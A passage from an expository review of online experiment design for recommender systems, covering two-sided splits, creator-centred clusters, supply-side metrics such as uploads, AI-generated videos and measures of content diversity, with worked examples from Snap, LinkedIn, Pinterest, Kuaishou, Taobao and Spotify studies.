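The limit on creators applied only to exploration content, meaning new or little-seen posts that were still getting their first reactions. The rest of the feed was unchanged. Viewers engaged much less with exploration content than viewers in the reference arm did.

| Exploration content, per viewer | 10% of viewers, 10% of creators | 2% of viewers, 2% of creators |
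|---|---|---|
| Story views | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| View time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Views of at least ten seconds | −16.7% | −38.5% |
| Completions | −19.0% | −41.8% |
| Sends to other people | −16.9% | −38.9% |

The first column is the cleaner comparison because both arms had the same number of viewers and differed only in the catalogue. Viewers opened almost as many stories but finished far fewer, as one would expect if the stories suited them less well. A week before the test, the arms differed by no more than about 1% on these metrics. The losses stayed stable over the two-month run, so they were not a brief reaction to the change.

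It is unlikely that the recommender simply ran out of posts to choose from. In server logs from a separate week, the system replaced the posts it had filtered out, and the number reaching the ranking model stayed within about 4% across arms. Viewers also spent 0.4% more time on established content, apparently as a substitute. This is partly why the effect on the whole feed was about ten times smaller than the effect on exploration content. But companies use two-sided splits mainly to test changes to exploration, so the design distorts the results they want to measure.

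It also affects creators. Snap's researchers compared creators in the two matched arms with a reference group that had 10% of creators but 70% of viewers. Exploration view time per creator was 32.1% lower in the 10% arm and 46.3% lower in the 2% arm, and creators submitted 2.4% and 3.6% fewer posts. These figures include the effect of a smaller audience, so they do not measure catalogue thinning alone. They do show that creators respond to lost reach, submitting roughly 0.08% fewer posts for each 1% of exploration view time lost. That is far less than the 0.5% assumed in the upload example, although exploration is only part of a creator's audience and creators might respond more strongly to losing other views.

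### Why a thinner catalogue gives worse matches

It may seem odd that 10% of a huge catalogue is not enough. *The Price of Isolation* explains this with a best-of-many model. Each candidate has a match quality for a given viewer, such as the time that person would spend watching it. The recommender shows the best of n candidates. If the test keeps only a fraction p of creators, the recommender has to choose from about p × n candidates, and

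loss = 1 − (expected best of p × n candidates) / (expected best of n candidates).

The loss from a smaller catalogue depends on how common exceptionally good matches are. If many candidates are close to the highest possible quality, the best of 100 is almost as good as the best of 1,000. But if a few candidates are far better than the rest, a smaller catalogue will often lack them.

In the second case, suppose that quality follows a power law, so the chance that a candidate's quality exceeds x is x^(−a). Among m candidates, about m × x^(−a) exceed x. The best candidate is typically near the point where this number equals one, which is x = m^(1/a). Therefore

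loss = 1 − (p × n)^(1/a) / n^(1/a) = 1 − p^(1/a).

The number of candidates, n, cancels out, so a platform with a thousand times as many posts would lose just as much by keeping 10% of them. The next table shows this loss under three distributions.

| Distribution of match quality | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a maximum | 0.9% | under 0.001% |
| Exponential | 31% | 16% |
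| Power law with a = 10 | 21% | 21% |

A lower value of a means that exceptional matches are more common, so thinning the catalogue reduces engagement more. Snap's researchers estimated a from the thin-catalogue arm. That arm had 10% of creators and the reference arm had 70%, so the fraction kept was one seventh. View time fell by 12.3%, and solving 1 − (1/7)^(1/a) = 0.123 gives a = 14.9. Completions fell by 19.0%, which gives a = 9.2.

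They then tried these values of a on a different experiment, which hid a random 10% of the catalogue from each viewer, much as an earlier Google study had done. The law predicted a 0.7% loss of view time and a 1.1% loss of completions. The measured losses were 1.2% and 0.9%, each with a margin of about 0.7 percentage points. This supports the general explanation, since viewers lost something even without any separation into arms, but the margins are too wide to test the exact values of a.

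### How large the arms have to be

A company can turn the formula around to find the smallest arm that keeps the loss within a chosen tolerance:

p = (1 − tolerance)^a.

For a 5% tolerance on view time, p is 0.95^14.9, or 47%. Each arm would need 47% of viewers and 47% of creators, so a two-arm experiment would occupy 94% of the platform. The same tolerance is impossible for completions, because p would be 0.95^9.2, or 62%, and two separate arms can't each have 62% of the population.

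| Accepted loss | Share per arm for view time (a = 14.9) | Share per arm for completions (a = 9.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 62% (impossible) |
| 10% | 21% | 38% |

A company could run two such experiments at once with 21% arms, or 25 with 2% arms. With the smaller arms, though, its viewers would get much worse exploration content than they would after a launch.

The formula is less certain than these percentages suggest. One comparison between two catalogue sizes cannot reveal the shape of the distribution, because any law with a single adjustable number can fit that comparison. Snap's researchers acknowledge this and use the power law as a cautious benchmark. They calculate that under a lognormal distribution, a plausible alternative, a candidate pool a hundred times larger would reduce a 19% loss only to 17%, and the practical advice would be nearly the same.

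The law also underestimates the damage in very small arms. For the 2% arm, it predicts losses of 21.3% in view time and 32.0% in completions, but the actual losses were 29.8% and 41.8%. One possible reason is that such a small arm has too few suitable posts for some interests, so the recommender fills the gaps with posts the viewer doesn't care for.

However, a real A/B test compares two arms of the same size, so if isolation lowers engagement by 12% in both, most of this loss cancels out when the company takes the difference. The Snap result therefore mainly makes the size of effects measured in such tests less certain. It is no reason to dismiss Google's finding that reserved slots help new videos, even though Google's later test gave each arm only 5% of creators.

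The cancellation is incomplete when the new system depends on the catalogue more or less than the old one does. Suppose a company tests a reserved slot for new posts. With the full catalogue, the new post in that slot would hold a viewer for 8 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for the established post it replaces, so the slot loses 2 seconds of view time. If the test reduces the number of available new posts but not established ones, and this lowers the new posts' view time by 12%, the new post holds the viewer for about 7 seconds. The test then measures a loss of about 3 seconds, so it overstates the view time lost by helping new creators by about 50%.

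Brennan and colleagues derive a general version of this error. When each arm gets half of the viewers and half of the items, their model gives

bias = ½ × (old system's benefit from data − new system's benefit from data) + ½ × (old system's benefit from the full catalogue − new system's benefit from it).

For example, if access to the full catalogue adds 6 minutes of daily viewing under the new system and 4 minutes under the old one, halving the catalogue reduces viewing by 3 minutes under the new system and 2 minutes under the old one. The test then understates the new system's advantage by 1 minute. Systems that are good at finding obscure videos probably benefit most from a large catalogue, so a two-sided split could undervalue the systems that would help small creators most.

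### Why Pinterest decided against the design

Pinterest considered the two-sided split for its work on new content but chose something else. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives three practical reasons.

The first is that dividing all of Pinterest's collections of content consistently between arms would be prohibitively expensive. Pinterest recommends content on its home feed, next to individual posts and in search, and each of these has several retrieval programs that draw on different collections of images, videos and products.

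Second, a test that gives viewers x% of the catalogue measures how they behave with only that share, whereas Pinterest wants to know what viewers lose from a change when everything is available. Its engineers also object that a restricted catalogue makes the service worse for people in the test, which limits how many experiments can run in parallel. Snap's measurements support both points.

Pinterest instead uses ordinary viewer-split tests with a metric for new content, alongside a long-term holdout. The metric counts positive engagement with "under-explored" posts, which have neither graduated nor had enough exposure to show that few people like them. Gudmundsson and colleagues acknowledge that symbiosis bias could make the test understate the gain, but they consider the bias minimal because graduated posts drop out of the metric the next day and viewers in the two arms mostly see different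 posts.

Pinterest's metric is a reasonable way to find out whether a change gives new posts more engagement. Measuring how creators respond, such as whether they post more, requires the two-sided split. Gudmundsson and colleagues list long-term value to creators as future work.

### What other designs could show about creators

*Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect Measurement* (2023) describes how LinkedIn measures creators' responses without dividing the catalogue. LinkedIn forms clusters, each with one creator and the viewers who interact with that creator most. Each viewer belongs to only one cluster. LinkedIn randomly assigns the creators to arms, and viewers get the feed of their creator's arm, while all the creators keep the old feed for their own reading. If the two groups of creators then behave differently, the reason must be how their audiences reacted to them.

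*Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) reports an early experiment of this kind, on a new feed that reduced viewers' engagement by 5% but increased likes, comments and reshares by 16%. Members whose audience had the new feed became 3.1% more engaged. Anyone deciding whether to launch the feed from the viewer-split test alone would have seen the 5% loss but not this gain. A change that raised viewers' engagement but gave creators less feedback would presumably pass the same test and discourage creators.

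The main difficulty is that audiences overlap. If 30% of each creator's audience is in the wrong arm, 70% of the audience is treated for creators in the treatment arm and 30% for creators in the control arm. If creators respond in proportion to the treated share, the test would measure only 40% of the true effect. It would measure 80% if only 10% of each audience were in the wrong arm.

Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, explain how LinkedIn reduced the leak from 30% to below 10%. The method removes a few of the creators with the worst overlap at a time and attaches their viewers to other creators before it removes any more. An earlier approach simply discarded the worst creators. It removed about 85% of all creators, leaving roughly 339,000 of 2.2 million, but lowered the leak only from 30.0% to 28.7%, because the discarded creators'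 viewers continued to interact with the remaining ones. A further version of the newer method first groups creators who share many viewers and puts each group in one arm, which cuts the remaining leak by about 56%.

Viewers in these clusters can still see everyone's posts, so the test avoids the small catalogue that Snap found. But it leaves out some of the most important creators. LinkedIn typically excludes the 0.1% with the largest networks because they cause too much overlap. Su and Yan reweight the results to represent all creators, but reweighting can't show how an excluded group would have responded. Complete newcomers are also missing because the method builds clusters from past interactions, and they have none.

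A *budget split*, used for promotions and advertisements, divides each advertiser's budget between the arms so that viewers in one arm cannot use up money meant for the other. LinkedIn introduced it in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020). Creators who pay for exposure could learn what their money would buy under each system. But the same person controls both halves of the budget, so the test cannot show whether they would spend or post more after a launch.

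In a *switchback*, the whole platform or a whole region alternates between the old and new systems. Everyone uses the same system at the same time, which avoids competition between arms and keeps the catalogue intact. This would show how each system distributes views among creators. It would measure uploads poorly, because creators deciding whether to make another video draw on their experience of both systems. Kwai's gradual gain over 21 days suggests that each period would need to last several weeks, and by then holidays or news events could also affect the comparison. Brennan and colleagues add that switchbacks expose a lot of traffic to an untested system at once.

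Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian (2025), in *Prioritized Ranking Experimental Design Using Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Platforms*, object to dividing the catalogue because customers lose access to items they might want. They propose showing treated items first to one group of customers and untreated items first to the other, while keeping every item available to both. In a simulation based on hotel searches, raising prices at all hotels reduced the share of customers who book by 5.0 percentage points. The estimated reduction was 4.7 points with the reordering method and 9.1 with a simple comparison of treated and untreated hotels. The method measures what customers do, but each hotel still deals with customers from both groups, so its owner would not experience anything like a full launch.

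| Design | What it could show about creators | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer-split test | Views that each creator gets from each arm | Creators respond to both arms at once |
| Two-sided split | Changes in both views and uploads | Thinner catalogue, so worse matches |
| Creator-centred clusters | How established creators respond to their audience | Overlapping audiences, and no newcomers or very large creators |
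| Budget split | What paid promotion achieves under each system | One person controls both halves of the budget |
| Switchback | How each system distributes views | Creators respond too slowly |

The best design depends on the kind of interference, which a company may not know in advance. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) scores six designs by how badly each could perform across a range of possibilities. Ordinary user assignment scored best for a set of advertising data, switchbacks for a set of shopping recommendations, and clusters for data from Kuaishou. Shekhar and Howard added simulated interference to the data and chose how to weigh bias against precision and cost, so the rankings are more an illustration than firm evidence of which design is best.

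The two-sided split is the only design in the table that directly measures the effect on uploads by new creators, but it covers only people who have already joined. Someone deciding whether to start a channel doesn't know which arm they would be in, so better prospects in one arm cannot attract more newcomers to it than to the other. Assigning whole countries to arms, as in the Google experiment that Brennan and colleagues analysed, could show whether better prospects attract newcomers, because people can see how other creators in their country are doing. But there are fewer than 200 countries, so small effects are hard to detect.

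## Supply-side gains, and whether viewing and creating rise together

Companies that test recommender changes often report a gain in a supply-side metric, which measures what creators do or receive, such as uploads or views of new content. They generally present the gain as good for creators. It often is, but all the usual supply-side metrics can also rise when creators are no better off, or even worse off.

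### What the metrics count

| Metric | What it counts | How it could rise without helping creators |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Items that creators post in a given period | Creators post more just to keep the audience they had |
| Active creators | People who post, or sometimes just open the app, on a given day | Creators spread the same number of videos over more days |
| Retained creators | Creators from one period who are still creating in the next | The ranking system penalises anyone who skips a week |
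| Views of new content | Views of items below a certain age or number of views | Views move from a creator's old videos to their new ones |
| Growth of new items | Views or sales that new items get after an introductory period | Sellers list old products again as new ones |

Suppose 100 creators each post seven videos every Sunday, so the average number of active creators per day is about 14. The platform then starts to favour people who post daily, and all 100 creators switch to one video a day. The average rises to 100, although the total number of videos is the same.

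Views of new content are the weakest evidence because the platform controls them directly, for example by reserving slots for new videos. After such a change, a creator who used to get 900 daily views on old videos and 100 on new ones might get 700 and 300. Views of the creator's new content would triple, but total daily views would stay at 1,000.

Uploads and retention are more informative because they depend on what creators decide to do. But a company that uses them to measure benefit has to assume that people who create more get more out of the platform.

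### LinkedIn's extra term for creators

LinkedIn's engineers state this assumption openly. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, describe a change to the feed's ranking score that gives weight to the person who wrote a post:

score = α × value to the viewer + (1 − α) × chance that the viewer reacts × value of a reaction to the creator.

A reaction is a like, comment or reshare. α controls how much the viewer's interests count compared with the creator's. In the first version, a reaction's value to the creator was e^(−expected reactions), so it was 1 for a creator who expected no reactions and 0.007 for one who expected five.

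For example, suppose α is 0.8 and two posts each have a 10% chance of getting a reaction. The first is worth 0.50 to the viewer, and its author expects five reactions. The second is worth 0.48, and its author expects none. The first scores 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.007 = 0.400, and the second scores 0.8 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.404. The second post therefore ranks higher, although it is worth slightly less to the viewer.

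LinkedIn tested this with creator-centred clusters, in which a creator's audience gets the new feed. The number of retained creators rose by 5.26% (p = 0.02) compared with a feed that had no creator term. In a separate viewer-split test, the engineers chose α so that the effect on viewers was neutral.

A second version replaced the simple formula with a model that predicts how much one more reaction would raise a person's chance of posting in the following week. Compared with the first version, 4.9% more people who posted, commented or reacted publicly got a response. The number of retained creators was 3.5% higher, but not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

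The 5.26% gain is fairly good evidence of benefit, because the change offered people more reactions without penalising anyone for staying silent. The size of the gain is less certain. Cluster tests have few units, so only large estimates reach significance, and those tend to be too high. Overlap between audiences pushes the estimates down.

The second version targets supply more directly, which makes it a less reliable guide to how much creators benefit. Suppose one more reaction would raise one person's chance of posting from 90% to 91% and another's from 10% to 15%. The model gives the second reaction five times as much weight, even if both people would enjoy the reaction equally. Someone who would post every week regardless gets almost no help. Tu and colleagues found that people who visited monthly were much more sensitive to feedback than daily or weekly visitors, so helping occasional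 users is a good way to increase posting, but it may not be what benefits creators most.

### More uploads at Google and more active creators in a Meta study

In Google's month-long test of a reserved slot for new videos, Wang and colleagues found that the number of videos with more than 1,000 daily impressions rose by 7.2%. Uploads also rose, by a growing amount as the test went on, which is better evidence of benefit because creators chose to post more.

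Some creators must have lost viewing time, though, because the total fell by 0.12% while small creators gained 5.5%. If small creators had 10% of viewing time before the change, the other creators lost about 0.7% of theirs. The higher uploads are therefore evidence that the slot helped small creators, but not that it helped creators as a whole.

In an experiment reported in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to influence what creators make. They argue that creators crowd around popular tastes because they can't see which viewers lack suitable content. In their simulated example, five creators could each serve one of five types of viewer, but several stayed near the most central taste, which left two types poorly served. When the platform halved the reward for serving the central type, the creators spread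 out.

Several of the researchers worked at Meta, and they tested the idea on a large, unnamed short-video platform. The existing system showed each viewer only the 1% of new videos that best matched them. Under the new system, groups of viewers whose satisfaction was lagging could get videos from the top 5%, 10% or more, so more creators could reach them. The three-week test was a two-sided split, with 3% of viewers and 3% of creators in each arm.

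Likes per impression rose by 1.13%, and new videos got 0.76% more impressions. Both results were statistically significant. The number of creators active on a given day rose by 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among the rest. For the larger creators, the weekly changes were −0.20%, +0.24% and +0.48%.

Yao and colleagues consider this trend promising and suggest that three weeks was too short for most creators to respond. That is plausible because creators responded gradually at Google and Kwai. But they give no confidence intervals or significance tests for the creator results, and three weekly figures of this size could easily be noise. The metric also counts creators among the app's daily active users, so it may include those who opened the app only to watch. This test gives much weaker evidence of a gain for creators than for viewers.

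### New products on Taobao

A test of Taobao's search engine measured whether new products kept selling after their introductory period. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Growth*, built a retrieval model that accounts for a new product's future sales as well as the chance of an immediate purchase. It predicts a product's orders with and without one early click and treats the difference as the click's value. The system then favours new products for which this value is high.

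The engineers assigned products to arms at random and paired each group of products with a group of shoppers, as in a two-sided split. In the week after a product's first 30 days, average daily sales were 20.0% higher with the new system. Like Google's discoverable corpus, this measure gives better evidence than a rise in early views, because a product that still sells after its introductory period has probably found buyers who want it.

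It is harder to tell whether sellers gained. The engineers assigned individual products, not sellers, to the two arms of the test, so one seller could have products in both. The test therefore cannot show whether a seller earned more overall, launched more products or stayed in business. The average could also depend on a few bestsellers.

In a separate viewer-split test, sales of new products rose by 5.39% and total search sales by 0.31%. The paper concludes from this that new products did not gain at the expense of others. That is right only if new products made up no more than about 5.8% of total sales (0.31/5.39). If they made up 10%, for example, their gain alone would have added 0.54% to the total, so older products must have lost sales.

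### What people see and how many people see them

A recommender can affect how much people create through what it shows them, which may inspire them, discourage them or take up their time. It can also affect how much they create through how many people it shows their work to. Two field experiments on short-video platforms largely separate these effects, because one changed people's feeds and the other changed their audiences.

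*The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, describes an experiment on a platform with over 380 million daily users. For eight days in January 2021, the platform hid some of its most popular creators from 10% of users. It chose 15% of the creators above a very high follower threshold, who made up less than 0.05% of all creators. The median popularity of the creators these users saw in a day fell by about 26% on average. The researchers then analysed 100,000 people who had both watched and uploaded at least one video in the previous month.

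Treated users spent 1.34% less time watching, but uploaded 2.71% more videos. Their videos could appear in everybody's feed, so they had no larger potential audience than control users. What they saw must have caused the extra uploads. Their number of followers and the likes, comments and shares on their videos did not change significantly.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who watch less have more time to make videos, and people who see fewer stars may think they have a better chance of success. The experiment can't separate the two. If the first explanation is right, almost any change that made the feed less engaging could increase uploads, and it would be odd to call that a benefit to creators.

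A full launch would also change creators' audiences, which this test could not measure. If both measured effects held across the whole platform, viewing time per uploaded video would fall by about 3.9%, because uploads would rise and total viewing time would fall. The actual figure could be very different, since people like those in the sample accounted for about 90% of uploads but only 30% of viewing time.

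To weigh the loss against the gain, the researchers built a model in which the platform values

total viewing time + w × number of uploads.

With w at zero, it was best to recommend the most popular creators possible, with a median at the 99th percentile of popularity among uploaded videos. At the platform's own w, which is confidential, the best median was the 94th percentile, and the total value was 5% higher. So a company that values uploads should promote its most popular creators less. But the formula leaves out creators' own interests, since it gives an upload the same value whether or not it finds an audience.

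In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analysed the second experiment, which changed creators' audiences. This creator-split test from March 2022 covered about 960,000 small creators, meaning those with fewer than 1,000 followers, a group that includes about 99% of the platform's creators. For two weeks, the recommender gave the treated creators' videos a higher weight. These creators received 266% more exposure and uploaded 5.87% more videos, with no significant fall in likes, comments or shares per view. Those who posted also replied to more of the comments on their videos.

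These creators gained an audience, but their uploads rose by only about 0.02% for each 1% of extra exposure, compared with 0.08% in Snap's experiment. Each extra view probably has less effect as the audience grows, as LinkedIn found for reactions, so the response to a boost this large may understate how much creators respond to ordinary changes. Two weeks may also have been too short to see the full response.

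Few creators responded, which the averages don't show. Only 19% uploaded anything during the test, and the median creator gained no followers. The average number of new followers was 290% higher in the treatment group, but a few big successes could account for much of this. Hu and colleagues report that the boost had a larger effect on small creators who were already relatively popular. This is true of the number of extra videos, but their uploads rose by only about 3%, compared with about 6% for the rest, because they already posted far more.

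A full launch could not easily give everyone the same boost. If small creators had 5% of all views, increasing their exposure by 266% would require another 13% of the platform's views, mostly from larger creators. The test measures the effect of boosting half of a group, and some of the exposure that half gains may be taken from the other half.

### Whether viewing has to fall

Hu and colleagues also analysed a viewer-split test of the opposite change. In December 2022, the platform removed a random half of small creators' videos from those it could recommend to 4.5 million viewers, with another 9.1 million viewers as a control group. Viewing time rose by 0.33%. Small creators' videos had therefore been reducing viewing time somewhat, as had the videos that replaced the hidden stars' in the 2021 experiment.

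They attribute the result mainly to quality, because viewers finished 15.7% of small creators' videos, compared with 36.0% of other creators'. But the recommender also has less data on small creators' videos and may show them to the wrong people. If poor matching is the main reason, the loss should shrink as the recommender improves.

The effect also varied between viewers. The most active 1.8%, who account for about half of all views, seemed to watch slightly less when small creators' videos disappeared. Hu and colleagues suggest that these viewers care more about variety. The difference between them and less active viewers is statistically significant, but the drop in their own viewing is not, so it is too early to conclude that small creators keep the heaviest users on the platform.

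Creation can increase without reducing viewing. LinkedIn retained more creators without making the feed worse for viewers, and Kwai increased the number of people uploading without losing watch time. The outcome seems to depend on what the company changes. Hiding star creators or raising every small creator's score overrides the recommender's predictions of what people want to watch, so viewing falls unless those predictions were wrong. Kwai looked for suitable viewers for each new video, which can help both creators and viewers. LinkedIn moved reactions from people who had plenty to people who had few, with little harm to readers.

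If viewing time falls during a test of a change that favours small creators, the change may therefore be a bad idea, or the company may have chosen the wrong viewers for those creators. Better matching is worth trying before concluding that creators can gain only if viewers lose.

### A model in which better matching reduces output

Better matching can itself discourage creators, at least in theory. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, model creators who always make the same kind of content and decide only how much of it to make. Each viewer has a fixed amount of attention. The chance that a viewer sees a given video is proportional to

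e^(β × how much the viewer likes that creator's content),

where β is the precision of matching. At β = 0, all videos have the same chance, so there is a lot of exploration. At a very high β, the viewer sees almost only the best match. A creator tries to get as many views as possible, after subtracting the cost of production.

For example, suppose two creators compete for 10,000 views, and making a video takes effort worth 500 views. Viewers value the first creator's videos at 1 and the second's at 0.5. If each of the first creator's videos is *a* times as likely to be shown as each of the second's, each creator makes 20 × a/(1 + a)² videos in equilibrium.

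| | a = 1 | a = 3 | a = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First creator's share of views | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Videos in total | 10 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| Average value to viewers | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| First creator's views minus costs | 2,500 | 5,625 | 8,100 |
| Second creator's views minus costs | 2,500 | 625 | 100 |

As matching becomes more precise, viewers are happier but creators make fewer videos. The first creator gets most of the views anyway, and the second can't win many by working harder. Yao and colleagues prove more generally that when all viewers have the same tastes, satisfaction always rises with β, and total output falls once β is above a certain level. They found the same pattern in simulations of 200 creators and 1,000 viewers with varied tastes.

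They interpret satisfaction as the platform's short-term interest and output as its long-term interest, since viewers need a continuing supply of new content. If this is right, a viewer-split test will favour too little exploration, because it detects the gain in satisfaction but not the later fall in output. But the model is static, and it does not include viewers leaving when there is too little to watch. The long-term value of output is assumed, through a weight much like w in the model by Zeng and colleagues, and the best amount of exploration depends on that weight.

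The model also shows why output is a poor measure of benefit. In the example, the two creators are jointly best off when they make the fewest videos, because the audience is fixed and extra videos take effort but only move views between them. Their combined gain is 5,000 at a = 1 and 8,200 at a = 9. However, the second creator is much worse off at a = 9 and might well quit. If a platform increased exploration, uploads would rise, helping the second creator and hurting the first.

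### AI-generated videos and the value of an upload

Upload counts are even less useful when a video takes hardly any work to make. In early 2024, a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users gave creators in its Local Life channel an AI video generator. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that between June 2024 and May 2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators used the tool, and AI-generated videos made up about 30% of the channel's content.

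The researchers matched 2,497 creators who had recently started using the AI tool with similar creators who hadn't. Over two months, AI users typically posted about four more videos, but their total views were about the same. Viewers liked the individual videos less. In matched comparisons, the share of views that passed the platform's minimum watch time was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI-generated videos, and the share of completed views was 2.7 points lower.

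Suppose 100 creators each post ten videos and get 1,000 views a week. Thirty of them start using AI and post twenty videos a week, but still get 1,000 views each. Uploads rise by 30%, which would look like an extraordinary gain in supply, but nobody's audience has grown, and average views per video fall from 100 to 77.

Creators who use AI may still be better off if the tool saves them enough work. Someone who used to spend ten hours on ten videos and now spends four hours on twenty, for the same audience, has gained six hours. Upload and view counts would not show this gain because they don't measure how much work creating takes.

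The comparison also can't show what happened to everyone else. If AI-generated videos crowded the feed and took views from all creators equally, both matched groups would lose the same amount, and the difference between them would be zero. A viewer-split test can miss a change in uploads for the same reason. The study is also observational, so creators who chose to use AI may differ from the others in ways the matching missed.

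The recommender partly offset the increase in AI-generated videos. These videos typically got 59 fewer impressions in their first month than comparable videos made by people, and new ones tended to get less exposure as more of them arrived. Shi and colleagues also compared two distribution algorithms, and the one that relied on the reactions of viewers in general showed fewer AI-generated videos than the one that relied on each individual's reactions. How much a larger supply harms viewers and other creators therefore depends partly on the ranking system, so a company can't judge the harm from the number of uploads.

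### When more supply is evidence of benefit

Creators usually post more either because posting has become more rewarding or because they need to post more to get what they got before. One way to tell which is to compare what a creator would get for the same output under the old and new systems.

Suppose a creator posts five videos a week and gets 1,000 views. If a change raises this to 1,200 views for the same five videos, the creator is better off whether or not they decide to make a sixth. If another change cuts the views for five videos to 800, the creator might make seven to get back to 1,000. Uploads can rise in both cases, but in the second the extra work only makes up for lost views.

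An ordinary viewer-split test can help explain why creators upload more. Both arms share a catalogue, so a difference in a creator's views between the arms can't be due to how much the creator uploads. If small creators get more views from the treatment arm, and a two-sided split then shows that they upload more, the extra uploads are probably a response to a real improvement. If they get fewer views in the first test but upload more in the second, the company should suspect that they are working harder to make up for the loss.

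The company also has to check whether the gain lasts. If every creator gets 20% more views and then posts 20% more videos, the average video gets only as many views as before, though each creator still has a larger audience. If total viewing doesn't grow, any views one creator gains come from other creators, so the company also needs to count the creators who lose views, including the large creators whom many of these metrics leave out.

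By this standard, the extra uploads in the boosted-traffic experiment are evidence of benefit to the creators who received the boost, because their audience grew before they posted more. The uploads that followed when popular creators were hidden are not evidence of benefit, since the people who posted more got no more followers or engagement per video.

The same caution applies when supply falls. Fewer uploads could mean that creators have lost their audience and are giving up, or that they no longer need to post every day to keep it. A guardrail on uploads alone would block the change in both cases, even though creators would welcome the second.

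## Three meanings of content diversity

A platform can get more uploads without giving people more variety. A thousand new videos might all be about football, or the recommender might show everyone the same ten of them. Companies that check for this usually track a diversity metric, but "diversity" can mean at least three things.

- *Variety per viewer* is how varied one person's viewing is, averaged over viewers.
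- *Difference between viewers* is how much one person's viewing differs from another's.
- *Platform-wide variety* is how varied the content, or the set of creators, is when everyone's views are added together.

### A measure for each meaning

*Shannon entropy*, which comes from information theory, can measure both variety per viewer and platform-wide variety. If p is a category's share of views,

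entropy = −(sum over categories of p × log₂ p),

and the unit is the bit. A viewer who watches only football has an entropy of 0. For someone who watches half football, a quarter cooking and a quarter news, it is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits,

because log₂ of 0.5 is −1 and log₂ of 0.25 is −2. Entropy rises with the number of categories and with how evenly the views divide between them. An even split gives 1 bit with two categories and 2 bits with four.

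To get variety per viewer, a company calculates the entropy of each person's views and takes the average. To get platform-wide variety, it adds up everyone's views first and calculates the entropy once. If everyone watches the same amount, the gap between these two numbers shows how much viewers differ:

platform-wide entropy = average entropy per viewer + difference between viewers.

The last term is zero when everyone watches the same mix. So if platform-wide variety stays constant, individual viewing can become more varied only if different people's viewing becomes more alike.

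*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) makes a similar split for content that has a position on a scale. It measures the variance within each person's viewing and the variance between people's averages. It then divides the second by the first to measure the *filter bubble* effect, in which people with different tastes have little viewing in common. Suppose four videos have positions 1, 3, 7 and 9 on a political scale. If one viewer watches 1 and 3 and another watches 7 and 9, the variance is 1 within viewers and 9 between them, so the ratio is 9. If the first watches 1 and 7 and the second watches 3 and 9, the variance is 9 within viewers and 1 between them, so the ratio is 1/9, although each video gets one view in both cases.

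### Four viewers and two genres

Suppose a platform has four viewers. One watches only pop, one only news, one only football and one only cooking. After a change to the recommender, each of them watches half pop and half news.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variety per viewer | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Difference between viewers | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Platform-wide variety | 2 bits | 1 bit |

A company that tracked only variety per viewer would record a clear gain, even though the platform's range had fallen from four genres to two. The football and cooking creators would have lost all their viewers.

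In the simulations in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019), recommendations widened the range of what each person consumed but made different people's consumption more alike. In simulations by Anwar and colleagues, recommenders based on past consumption also made people's viewing more alike, but hardly changed the variety of what each person watched.

A viewer-split test can detect the loss of range in the example, because the company can pool the views within each arm and compare the two entropies. But platform-wide entropy is not an average over viewers, as most A/B metrics are, so the company has to calculate it separately. As with uploads, the test would still miss the effect of any football creators giving up.

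### The Spotify podcast experiment

Spotify's test of podcast recommendations had nearly the opposite result. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in April and May 2019, the subscribers saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. The control group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. For the treatment group, a model chose podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic information. Both versions were designed only to increase podcast listening.

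| Outcome | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% |
| People who streamed at least one podcast | +36.33% |
| Category entropy, among people who streamed | −11.51% |
| Category entropy, among all users | +21.16% |
| Difference between listeners | +5.96% |
| Gini coefficient across the top 1,000 podcasts | from 0.692 to 0.642 |

Podcast listening rose, but each listener's choices covered a narrower range of categories. Listeners also became less alike, as measured by comparing each person's mix of categories with the average mix. Across the platform, streams were spread more evenly over podcasts, so less popular shows got a larger share.

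The two entropy figures have opposite signs because the per-user average includes people who stream nothing, whose entropy is zero. Personalisation raised the number of listeners by 36.3% and lowered the average listener's entropy by 11.5%, so average entropy per user rose by about 21% (1.363 × 0.885 ≈ 1.21). That rise is a legitimate result, since a person who goes from no podcasts to two kinds of podcast has more variety, but it doesn't measure what happened to people who would have listened anyway.

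Comparing only listeners can also mislead, because the treatment changed who listened. If the extra listeners mostly tried a single show, average diversity would fall even if nobody's listening became narrower. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast in either arm. The entropy of these people's listening fell by 0.07, on a scale where an even split between two categories scores 0.69, so the narrowing was probably real but modest. They also streamed slightly fewer podcasts, which may explain part of the drop.

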